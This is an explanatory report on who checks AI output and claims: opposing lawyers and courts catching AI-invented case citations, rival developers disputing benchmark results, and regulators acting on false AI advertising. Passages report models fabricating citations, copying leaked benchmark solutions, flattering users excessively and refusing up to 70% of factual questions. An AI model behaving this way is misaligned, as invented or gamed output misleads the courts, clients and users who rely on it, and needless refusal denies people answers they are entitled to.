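A quick search shows only whether a decision exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in real filings into five kinds: decisions that do not exist, names that do not match the page reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real decisions that do not support the point. The researchers planted such errors in excerpts from genuine briefs and had AI agents look for them. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the first two kinds. GPT-5 found 84% of all the errors but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. About six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no errors.

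Newer models will probably do better, but they will still need access to the court decisions. Commercial databases in the United States can charge up to 100 dollars a query, and the free ones have gaps, so failing to find a case is weak evidence by itself that the case doesn't exist. A Canadian tribunal described the same check as "a simple search", but Canada has a free database that covers nearly all recent judgments.

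Judges increasingly make those who file fake citations compensate the opponent who had to deal with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Such an award repays the cost of checking only when the check finds something. Otherwise the lawyer has to bill her client or absorb the cost, so her main reason to check is still the chance of winning the argument.

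An opposing lawyer has less reason to check the other side's brief when she expects to win anyway. In three appeals, the side that missed the errors in its opponent's brief was defending a decision it had already won. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that the opponents seem to have noticed only when the court raised the matter. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes the other two appeals, both from 2026. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half the cases in a brief either did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten others that the brief misrepresented.

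*Landberg* also had two defendants, the city and a landowner. The city's lawyer said she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. Perhaps each defendant relied on the other to check the rest, which would be free riding in a group of two.

Courts have begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The *Noland* court fined the lawyer who filed the fakes 10,000 dollars but refused to award his opponents their legal fees, because they had not alerted it. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court said it should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, though it did not punish the lawyer who had failed to check. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own papers are accurate would be a slippery slope. Withholding fees is milder, and it gives a lawyer who expects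 to win anyway a reason to spend an hour checking the other side's citations.

### What the Charlotin database can show

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting court decisions about material invented by AI in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed his collection on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States, where court records are easier to get. People representing themselves accounted for 59% of the American cases and lawyers for 39%. A separate British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), attributes 64% to people without lawyers and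 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

These shares may understate how often lawyers file invented cases. Someone who sues a company without a lawyer will usually face the company's lawyer, who knows how to look up a case. If that lawyer files an invented case, the person suing may have no access to a commercial legal research service and may not know that AI can make up decisions. The lawyer's error is then less likely to reach the database of such errors.

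The database does not record who noticed each error. Pfefferkorn's analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, includes some errors that opponents reported and others that courts found, but nobody has established how often each happens.

The database also cannot show what share of invented citations anyone catches. It covers only decisions in which a court discussed the AI material, so it omits every fake that went unnoticed and most of those that a filer withdrew before the judge commented. It would also omit a fake that an opponent spotted and used to negotiate a settlement.

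The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in earlier models. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the free default. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Charlotin may still be right, because developers have released several generations of models since then. But the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The count would also fall if models stopped inventing cases and began misdescribing real ones, because opponents would find those errors harder to spot.

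### When the court relies on an invented case

If neither side checks, an invented case can end up in a ruling. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute between former partners over a dog, one partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer replied without questioning them and later included both in a draft order, which the judge adopted. The second lawyer's client lost and appealed. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it let the order stand because his own lawyer had put them in the draft.

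A judge may rely on a nonexistent case even after opposing lawyers have reported it. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a protective order for her son, and the father's lawyers cited a case that did not exist. Her lawyers promptly told the trial judge, who nevertheless copied the passage, including a missing space, into the ruling against her. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the matter to a different judge more than a year after her lawyers had reported the problem.

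In two American rulings from 2025, the errors came from the judges' staff. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and contained made-up quotations. In a letter to the administrators of the federal courts, Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that a lawyer for CorMedix, which had lost the motion, listed the errors in a letter on 22 July. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that shareholders suing another company had by then cited it as precedent.

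The other ruling came from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi on 20 July. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that the ruling named parties who were not in the case, misquoted state law and referred to a case that does not exist. The state attorney general's office, which had lost, pointed out the errors. Wingate replaced the order, removed the original from the public record and called the mistakes "clerical". He did not disclose that a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity until a senator wrote to him.

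In both cases, the losing side checked the ruling. The winners had no reason to look for faults in a decision that favoured them. CorMedix's lawyer also protected other people, because judges and lawyers elsewhere could have relied on the opinion for years. A fabrication in a brief is less likely to spread, so exposing it mainly helps the parties to that case.

### What other people gain from a sanction

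Courts publish some sanctions to warn other lawyers. The *Noland* court gave this reason for publishing its opinion, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reproduces an order in which a judge directed that the order be published to deter others. Such warnings have had limited success. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by 12 October 2026. More lawyers were also using AI, so the figures do not show that the warnings had no effect.

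The size of the penalties may help explain why more lawyers did not start checking their citations. In American cases involving lawyers where the database records a sum, the median penalty is 3,000 dollars. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at 300 dollars an hour. The penalty alone would justify the check only if she thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that someone would catch a fake in her brief. Public embarrassment and the risk of suspension lower that threshold, but only for lawyers who suspect that their citations could be false, and Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent a case.

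A sanction also does not fix the model. Each new brief may contain different fabrications, so the opposing lawyer has to check it from scratch. The developer is not a party to the case and may never hear about it. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database does not identify the AI tool. By contrast, when heavy users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic could fix the product for everyone.

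The errors that opposing lawyers catch become more useful once someone collects them. Liu and colleagues used more than 1,000 filings, including many from Charlotin's database, to work out which errors an automatic checker needs to find, and made their test set public. Charlotin used what he learned to build a commercial reference checker. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, that let anyone compare a document with real court records. These tools help people who cannot afford a commercial database, many of whom have no lawyer to check for them.

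### Papers that nobody contests

This kind of checking depends on having an opponent. If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment after hearing only one side. If both sides agree on an order, neither gains by finding a fault in it. A judge or clerk may still look up the citations, but in an uncontested matter no one warns them that anything is wrong, and a busy court has good reason to spend its time on other cases.

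Nobody is likely to appeal such a ruling either, and an appeal can be the first time anyone looks closely. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, a report from the technology site Ars Technica, describes a Georgia divorce court's order that denied a wife's petition and relied partly on two fictitious cases. The appeals court exposed them after she challenged the order. Her husband's response to the appeal cited another 11 cases that were invented or irrelevant.

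Some courts are therefore making the people who write the papers do more of the checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are real. This would give signers a reason to check, but a false promise could still go unnoticed if nobody contests the filing. Wingate requires more of his own staff, who must now print every case a draft cites and attach it to the draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. They cannot do this if the case does not exist.

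## Rival developers who dispute each other's capability claims

When an AI developer announces that its new model beats all others, its rivals may lose customers who choose from published rankings, engineers who want to work for the leader, and investors. Unlike most users, rivals have staff who know how the tests work and enough computing power to run them. In the condition F × V + R > C, a rival's private return R can be very large, and its cost C is often small because developers already test their competitors' models to compare them with their own.

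In the best-known disputes over capability claims since early 2025, people with little or no commercial stake, rather than rivals, usually found the fault first.

### The Grok 3 chart

Rivals respond fastest when a claim misrepresents their own model. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Within days, OpenAI employees pointed out that the chart included Grok 3's score when it answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, but omitted o3-mini-high's score by the same method. This method usually raises a model's score, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree. Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high when only first answers were counted.

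Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, although those compared OpenAI's models only with one another. An outsider, rather than either company, drew a chart that scored nearly all the models in the same way. The chart still omitted the cost, and 64 answers cost roughly 64 times as much as one. Neither company had much reason to mention the cost, since both used repeated answers to advertise their models.

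### Running the test again

To check a competitor's score, someone usually has to repeat the test. Reiter (2025) describes how the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, on OpenAI's o1 model and got about 30%, where OpenAI had reported 48.9%. Much of the gap probably came from the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and try again. Reiter thinks OpenAI's choices could perhaps be justified, but that they made its score useless for comparison with other systems.

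The problem persisted in 2026. In the first week of September, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026) writes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best published coding scores, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. He doubts that ranking because the companies disclosed very little about their scaffolds, prompts and methods. A rival that gets a lower score for Muse Spark cannot prove Meta's figure wrong without knowing how Meta ran the test.

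The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests every model itself with the same simple scaffold. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS staff also found faults in the testing software and contributed fixes, which help anyone who uses that software. A model may do worse with the common scaffold than with the one its developer sells, so a customer who uses the developer's own coding tool may learn more from the developer's figure, if the developer reported it honestly.

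### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, scores and ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. On 5 April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and said that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417, which put it in second place.

AI researchers who read the announcement closely noticed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI answers, Meta had tuned this version for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no simple answer. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd.

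The clue was in Meta's own fine print, where any careful reader could have found it as easily as a rival. Surge AI went further, examining 500 votes on the site and disagreeing with 52% of them. Surge would gain if developers paid for expert ratings instead of relying on free votes, so its figure needs an independent check, but the fall from second place to 32nd does not depend on that figure.

### A competitor studies the leaderboard

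Later that month a competitor did take the lead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is by researchers at Cohere, which develops its own language models, and at Stanford, MIT and other universities, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The paper draws on about two million votes involving 243 models. It found that LMArena had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

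In the paper's simulation, a company that tests ten versions raises its best score by about 100 points. Under LMArena's scoring system, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 would gain about 130 points, so each extra version adds less than the one before.

Luck explains only part of this gain. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the scores differed by 17 points. If that gap is typical, luck alone would give the best of ten versions only 20 to 25 points, and the rest would come from picking a version that voters actually like more. That seems harmless if the company releases that version and voters like it for good reasons, but neither was true of Llama 4.

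LMArena defended its policy by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, but Meta had just shown this to be untrue in at least one case. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the defense missed the main objection. He argued that if a company can discard dozens of scores without anyone seeing them, the leaderboard rewards it for gaming the system, and the public doesn't learn how often its attempts fail.

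LMArena (now Arena) also disputed some of the paper's numbers. *Our Response* says the paper put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. A gap that wide suggests the two sides define "open" differently. The discrepancy affects the paper's complaint that the site favours companies with closed models, but not its finding about private tests.

Cohere had an obvious interest in embarrassing three larger competitors, but the paper's academic co-authors and an experiment that anyone with access to the site could attempt made it more credible. Meta, Google and Amazon were already running the private tests before Cohere's researchers began studying them, and had no reason to complain.

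### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, many of them still open. In October 2025, according to the German AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones and got part of the way with 11 more.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, then wrote "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

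Bloom could refute the claim in a few sentences because it depended on a word he had chosen himself. Google DeepMind's excellent mathematicians would have had to search the literature on ten problems to reach the same conclusion. Hassabis heads a competing laboratory, so his rebuke was newsworthy and probably brought the correction to many people who had never heard of Bloom's website.

Bloom also defended the model, saying that its ability to search the literature was already impressive. Hassabis, as a rival, had no reason to add that, and a reader who saw only his comment might have made the opposite mistake of concluding that GPT-5 was useless to mathematicians.

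A year later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Weil's 2025 post had given only a count of problems, whereas the 2026 release contained complete arguments that any competent mathematician could check without access to the model or help from a rival.

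### Broken questions and leaked answers

A developer can also criticize the test on which a competitor did well. OpenAI has done this twice, first with a test of its own. In August 2024 it created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. For each task, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

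OpenAI's engineers first looked for broken tasks by having at least six experienced programmers review each of the 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

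OpenAI then searched for leaked answers. Because the software projects are public, a model may have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI noticed that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI next gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns per task to coax them out of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and the strongest cases were checked to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some solutions. Given only a task's reference number, Gemini produced the description and the exact code change.

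The 80.9% belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, so OpenAI was discrediting a test that a competitor led. But OpenAI also reported the problem in its own model. It published examples but no count for each model, so readers cannot tell whose score had benefited most. Other people had already documented some of the broken tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks made by Scale AI, but the replacement lasted less than five months.

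| 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | OpenAI | Recommended SWE-Bench Pro, having found fewer leaked answers in it |
| 24 February | A contributor to the LessWrong forum | Published an audit of 100 random tasks and urged people not to switch |
| Mid-June | Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models | Dropped the test from its coding index because some models were copying solutions |
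| July | OpenAI | Estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation |

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* used Claude to examine the benchmark's tasks and found that many of the hidden tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One test required a wrong answer, failing any program that correctly reported that the number 3 was not in a list. A reader later audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. He reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

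OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a more expensive audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks. Depending on which count is used, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, even if the models passed every sound one. Some tests may have been too lenient, or models may have found the answers elsewhere.

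OpenAI had a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro dropped. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex tool, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on it, against 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its index, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one version of Claude Code. A Chinese news report, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), relays another complaint, that OpenAI turned against the test just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI.

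The critics may be right about the timing, but the finding does not depend on OpenAI's word, because the forum contributor and the reader had already reached similar conclusions with less money and no model to sell. OpenAI's stake gave it a reason to pay for five engineers for each of 286 tasks, which the other two could not afford, but it did so only after recommending the test for months.

### Why good benchmarks are scarce

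Nobody with a large stake had audited SWE-Bench Pro properly before developers began to quote scores from it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* offers a model to explain this. The maker of a sound benchmark receives only a fraction α of its value to everyone who uses the results, so the maker stops investing in it long before the public would want. The fraction α plays the same role as Olson's F.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In the paper's formula, a question's power to distinguish between AI models is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z is how far its answer has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't distinguish between them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to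 80.3% in eight months, so even a flawless version would soon have needed harder tasks.

Harder evaluation tasks need scarcer experts. The paper reports that specialists earn a premium over their normal pay, and that this premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. These figures come from micro1, which supplies such specialists and would benefit if developers believed these experts were scarce. But OpenAI's two audits also needed several experienced engineers per task just to find out whether existing questions worked.

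A developer could afford all this, but it would rather fund a test that suits its own models. The paper points out that it can do so without falsifying anything, by influencing which skills the test covers and when an unfavourable question is retired. Competitors know this and may discount the results, as Google did with OpenAI's SimpleQA.

Keeping benchmark questions secret makes the distrust harder to resolve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping current questions private, to prevent leaks, while publishing how an independent body writes and checks them. That would have stopped models from memorising SWE-Bench Pro, but it would also have prevented a forum contributor from auditing 100 of its tasks the day after OpenAI endorsed it. Users would depend on whoever the independent body allowed to inspect the questions.

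### Advertising challenges

Companies in other industries have a formal way to dispute a competitor's claims. In the United States, they can go to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971. BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs it, stresses that it is not part of the government. NAD asks the advertiser for substantiation, the evidence a company must have before making a claim, so the challenger does not have to prove the claim false.

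The forum's caseload shows how much checking companies will do when they stand to gain from it. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 closed cases, including follow-ups on earlier decisions. Competitors brought 106, NAD opened 34, public-interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. In 65 of the competitors' cases, NAD assessed the claims or the advertiser changed them, and NAD found the advertising fully supported in only five of those.

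AI companies have barely used the National Advertising Division (NAD) to challenge each other's claims. No leading developer of language models appears among the challengers in 2025, and NAD opened the main AI cases on its own initiative. It found that a study behind one of Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant had measured whether people felt more productive, not whether they were. It also objected that Apple had implied some AI features were available when they weren't. In one competitor case, the scanning company Prenuvo challenged Ezra AI over advertising for full-body MRI scans, but the annual report classes it as a dispute about implied claims.

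The pattern continued in 2026. In June, *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) described an inquiry into Kami Vision's fall-detection system as NAD's fourth AI inquiry in 12 months. SafelyYou had claimed that its own system detected falls "with over 99% accuracy". *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, reports that NAD also opened that case itself, as it often does with safety claims that consumers cannot easily check. Rival makers of fall detectors could presumably have tested the 99% figure and gained sales by refuting it, but NAD brought the case.

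A competitor can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. A successful plaintiff can get the advertisement stopped and recover lost profits, and sometimes more. But only a business that has lost sales or reputation can sue. In 2023 MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay under the act for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". The judge dismissed the case because the firm could not show that it had lost any clients. The Federal Trade Commission, which did not need to show such a loss, acted against DoNotPay the following year.

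AI developers prefer to argue on social media partly because it is faster. In January 2024, the Chinese company Laifen agreed to stop calling its hair dryers the "fastest" after a challenge by Dyson. Dyson complained in October that the claims were still appearing. NAD announced only in February 2026 that it would refer the matter to the authorities, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Laifen to Federal and State Regulatory Authorities* (2026). An AI developer would probably have replaced the disputed model several times by then. OpenAI's staff made their point about the Grok 3 chart within days and at almost no cost.

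### What rivals leave alone

A formal challenge may also provoke a counter-challenge. In 2025 ZenBusiness, which helps people set up companies, challenged the advertising of its competitor Tailor Brands, and Tailor Brands challenged ZenBusiness later that year. Two sellers of probiotics also challenged each other. Mobile phone companies do this so often that they seem to treat it as an ordinary expense. It might burden an AI developer more, because an opponent could demand evidence for years of the developer's own charts and scores. Babuschkin turned the Grok 3 argument back on OpenAI with a single post.

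A developer that wants to test a rival's closed model needs an account with that rival. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow tests of performance and safety, which the industry treats as normal. Even so, a company that publishes an embarrassing result about a competitor has to consider that it might later lose access.

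Rivals gain least from exposing a fault they share. If every model has seen the answers to a test, a developer that reveals this casts doubt on its own scores too. OpenAI did reveal this about SWE-bench Verified, but only after progress on the test had slowed and a competitor had taken the lead. Rivals are less likely to expose weaknesses in safety. A company that shows a competitor's chatbot flatters users invites journalists to try the same questions on its own chatbot.

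The best counterexample is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on many of its tests, a result it had little commercial reason to publish. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but that o3 was generally better at resisting attempts to break its safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

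Models from both companies showed excessive flattery. A rival would normally not report a fault that its own models shared, but the exchange made reporting safer because each company was exposing itself to the other. With only two participants, each would have noticed at once if the other had held back, as in Olson's intermediate group. Google, Meta and xAI took no part, though they could read the results and copy the tests for free.

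The agreement also limited the exchange. Each company chose to take part and knew that the other would publish, but customers most need a check on developers that would refuse. Neither company set out to test whether the other's published safety claims were true. The results came late for people choosing a chatbot, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 almost three weeks earlier and made it the default model in ChatGPT.

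## Regulators who act against false claims about AI

A developer can decline a joint test with its competitors more easily than it can ignore a regulator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC doesn't need to have lost a sale or suffered an injury to demand the evidence behind an advertisement.

American law requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC set out this duty in 1972, in a case against Pfizer, which had advertised a sunburn lotion as able to numb the nerves in burnt skin. The commissioners dismissed the case but kept the rule. They reasoned that a manufacturer has the equipment and knowledge to test its product, which most customers lack, so one test by the seller costs society much less than a separate test by every buyer.

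The seller pays for the test and recovers the cost through its price, so all paying customers contribute a little, whether or not they would have volunteered. This avoids much of the free-rider problem among customers.

The duty to have a reasonable basis for advertising claims also makes the FTC's work easier. The agency can ask for the advertiser's evidence and show that it is missing or weak, without having to prove how the product really performs. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of the tests and what experts in the field would expect. A claim that a scanner finds guns needs stronger support than a claim that a chatbot writes good poems. Vague praise, such as a developer calling a model its "most helpful yet", needs no evidence because it can't be tested.

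A seller's tests of its own product are not independent. The FTC expects qualified people to run the tests objectively, using methods accepted in their field, but outsiders rarely see the results unless the agency demands them.

### From complaint to order

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests on general-purpose text had found it to be 53% accurate, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had said the tool drew on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when its model had been trained to classify only academic text.

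An FTC case usually starts with a nonpublic investigation. The staff can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If the commissioners find reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they vote to issue a complaint. A company that contests the complaint can have a trial before an administrative judge, then appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. Most small companies settle. Workado, for example, agreed to a proposed order, which the FTC opened to public comment for 30 days and made final in August 2025.

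The order forbids Workado to claim that its detector is accurate unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado also had to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then annually for three more years. Workado paid nothing, but a company that breaks a final order risks a civil penalty, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025.

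Any customer could have discovered the problem with Workado's detector in an afternoon by testing it on 20 texts of known origin. A detector that was 53% accurate would be expected to get about nine wrong, while one that was 98% accurate would probably get none or one wrong. A customer who ran this test and cancelled her subscription would have protected only herself, whereas the FTC's order stopped Workado from making the claim to anyone.

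### Claimed and measured accuracy

In a comment to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) lists Workado, DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv as cases about how well an AI product works. The table also includes a settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records.

| Company and product | Claim | What the agency alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
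| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | None |
| DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" | Could do the work of a human lawyer | The company had never tested this | 193,000 dollars |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Trained on millions of faces, free of racial and gender bias | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, with no adequate evidence about bias | None |
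| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects weapons and ignores harmless objects | Missed weapons and flagged laptops and water bottles | None |
| Pieces Technologies, patient summaries | Fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | None |

In the DoNotPay case, the substantiation requirement let the FTC act without testing the chatbot against a lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never made that comparison itself and had employed no lawyers to judge the results. Nobody has therefore measured how good the robot lawyer was.

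In the IntelliVision case, the FTC could use measurements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests facial recognition software submitted by developers and publishes the results. IntelliVision claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but as of December 2023 its software was not among the 100 best that the institute had tested. An ongoing public test like this saves a regulator much of the initial work that can stop a customer from checking at all.

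Evolv sold its scanners to hundreds of schools. In October 2022 one scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. The FTC alleged that when the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half of its alarms were false. A more sensitive setting can find more knives, but it also stops more people carrying laptops, so a company that advertises high detection and few false alarms without giving a setting has not told buyers which they will get. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they set a sepsis alarm. New York's police, another large customer, published their own numbers from a 2024 subway trial, in which they recorded 12 knives, no guns and 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans.

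Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the FTC had objected to its past marketing, not its technology. That is a fair reading of a case about advertising, but it would do little to reassure a school that had relied on the marketing.

The Pieces figure was much harder to check than Workado's. If the true rate of severe errors were one in 100,000, a hospital that read 100,000 summaries would still have about a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reader.

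Texas's attorney general said in September 2024 that his investigation had found Pieces's figures likely to be inaccurate, but he did not publish a measured rate either. Pieces said it had reported its error rate correctly. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain the figure's meaning and calculation or hire an independent auditor to support it. A hospital could learn a lot from the explanation alone, because the rate depends heavily on what Pieces counts as "severe".

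In August 2026 the FTC ordered Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. Cox's marketing arm had offered advertisers a service called Active Listening, which it said used AI to pick up useful remarks from conversations near phones and other devices. An advertiser can see whether a campaign brings in customers, but it can rarely see how the seller chose who received the ads. A regulator can check this if it has the power to demand records.

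None of these companies is a leading developer of language models. Small companies are probably easier to pursue because they often settle quickly and sometimes advertise a single number that is plainly wrong. A large developer is more likely to publish a score that is accurate under conditions it chose, as in the disputes over coding benchmarks.

### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 in the first SEC settlements over exaggerated claims about AI. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to help an AI system predict which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that it had no such system.

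In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances.

Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, a shopping app he founded. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. They allege that he told investors the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true share was effectively zero and workers overseas were placing the orders by hand.

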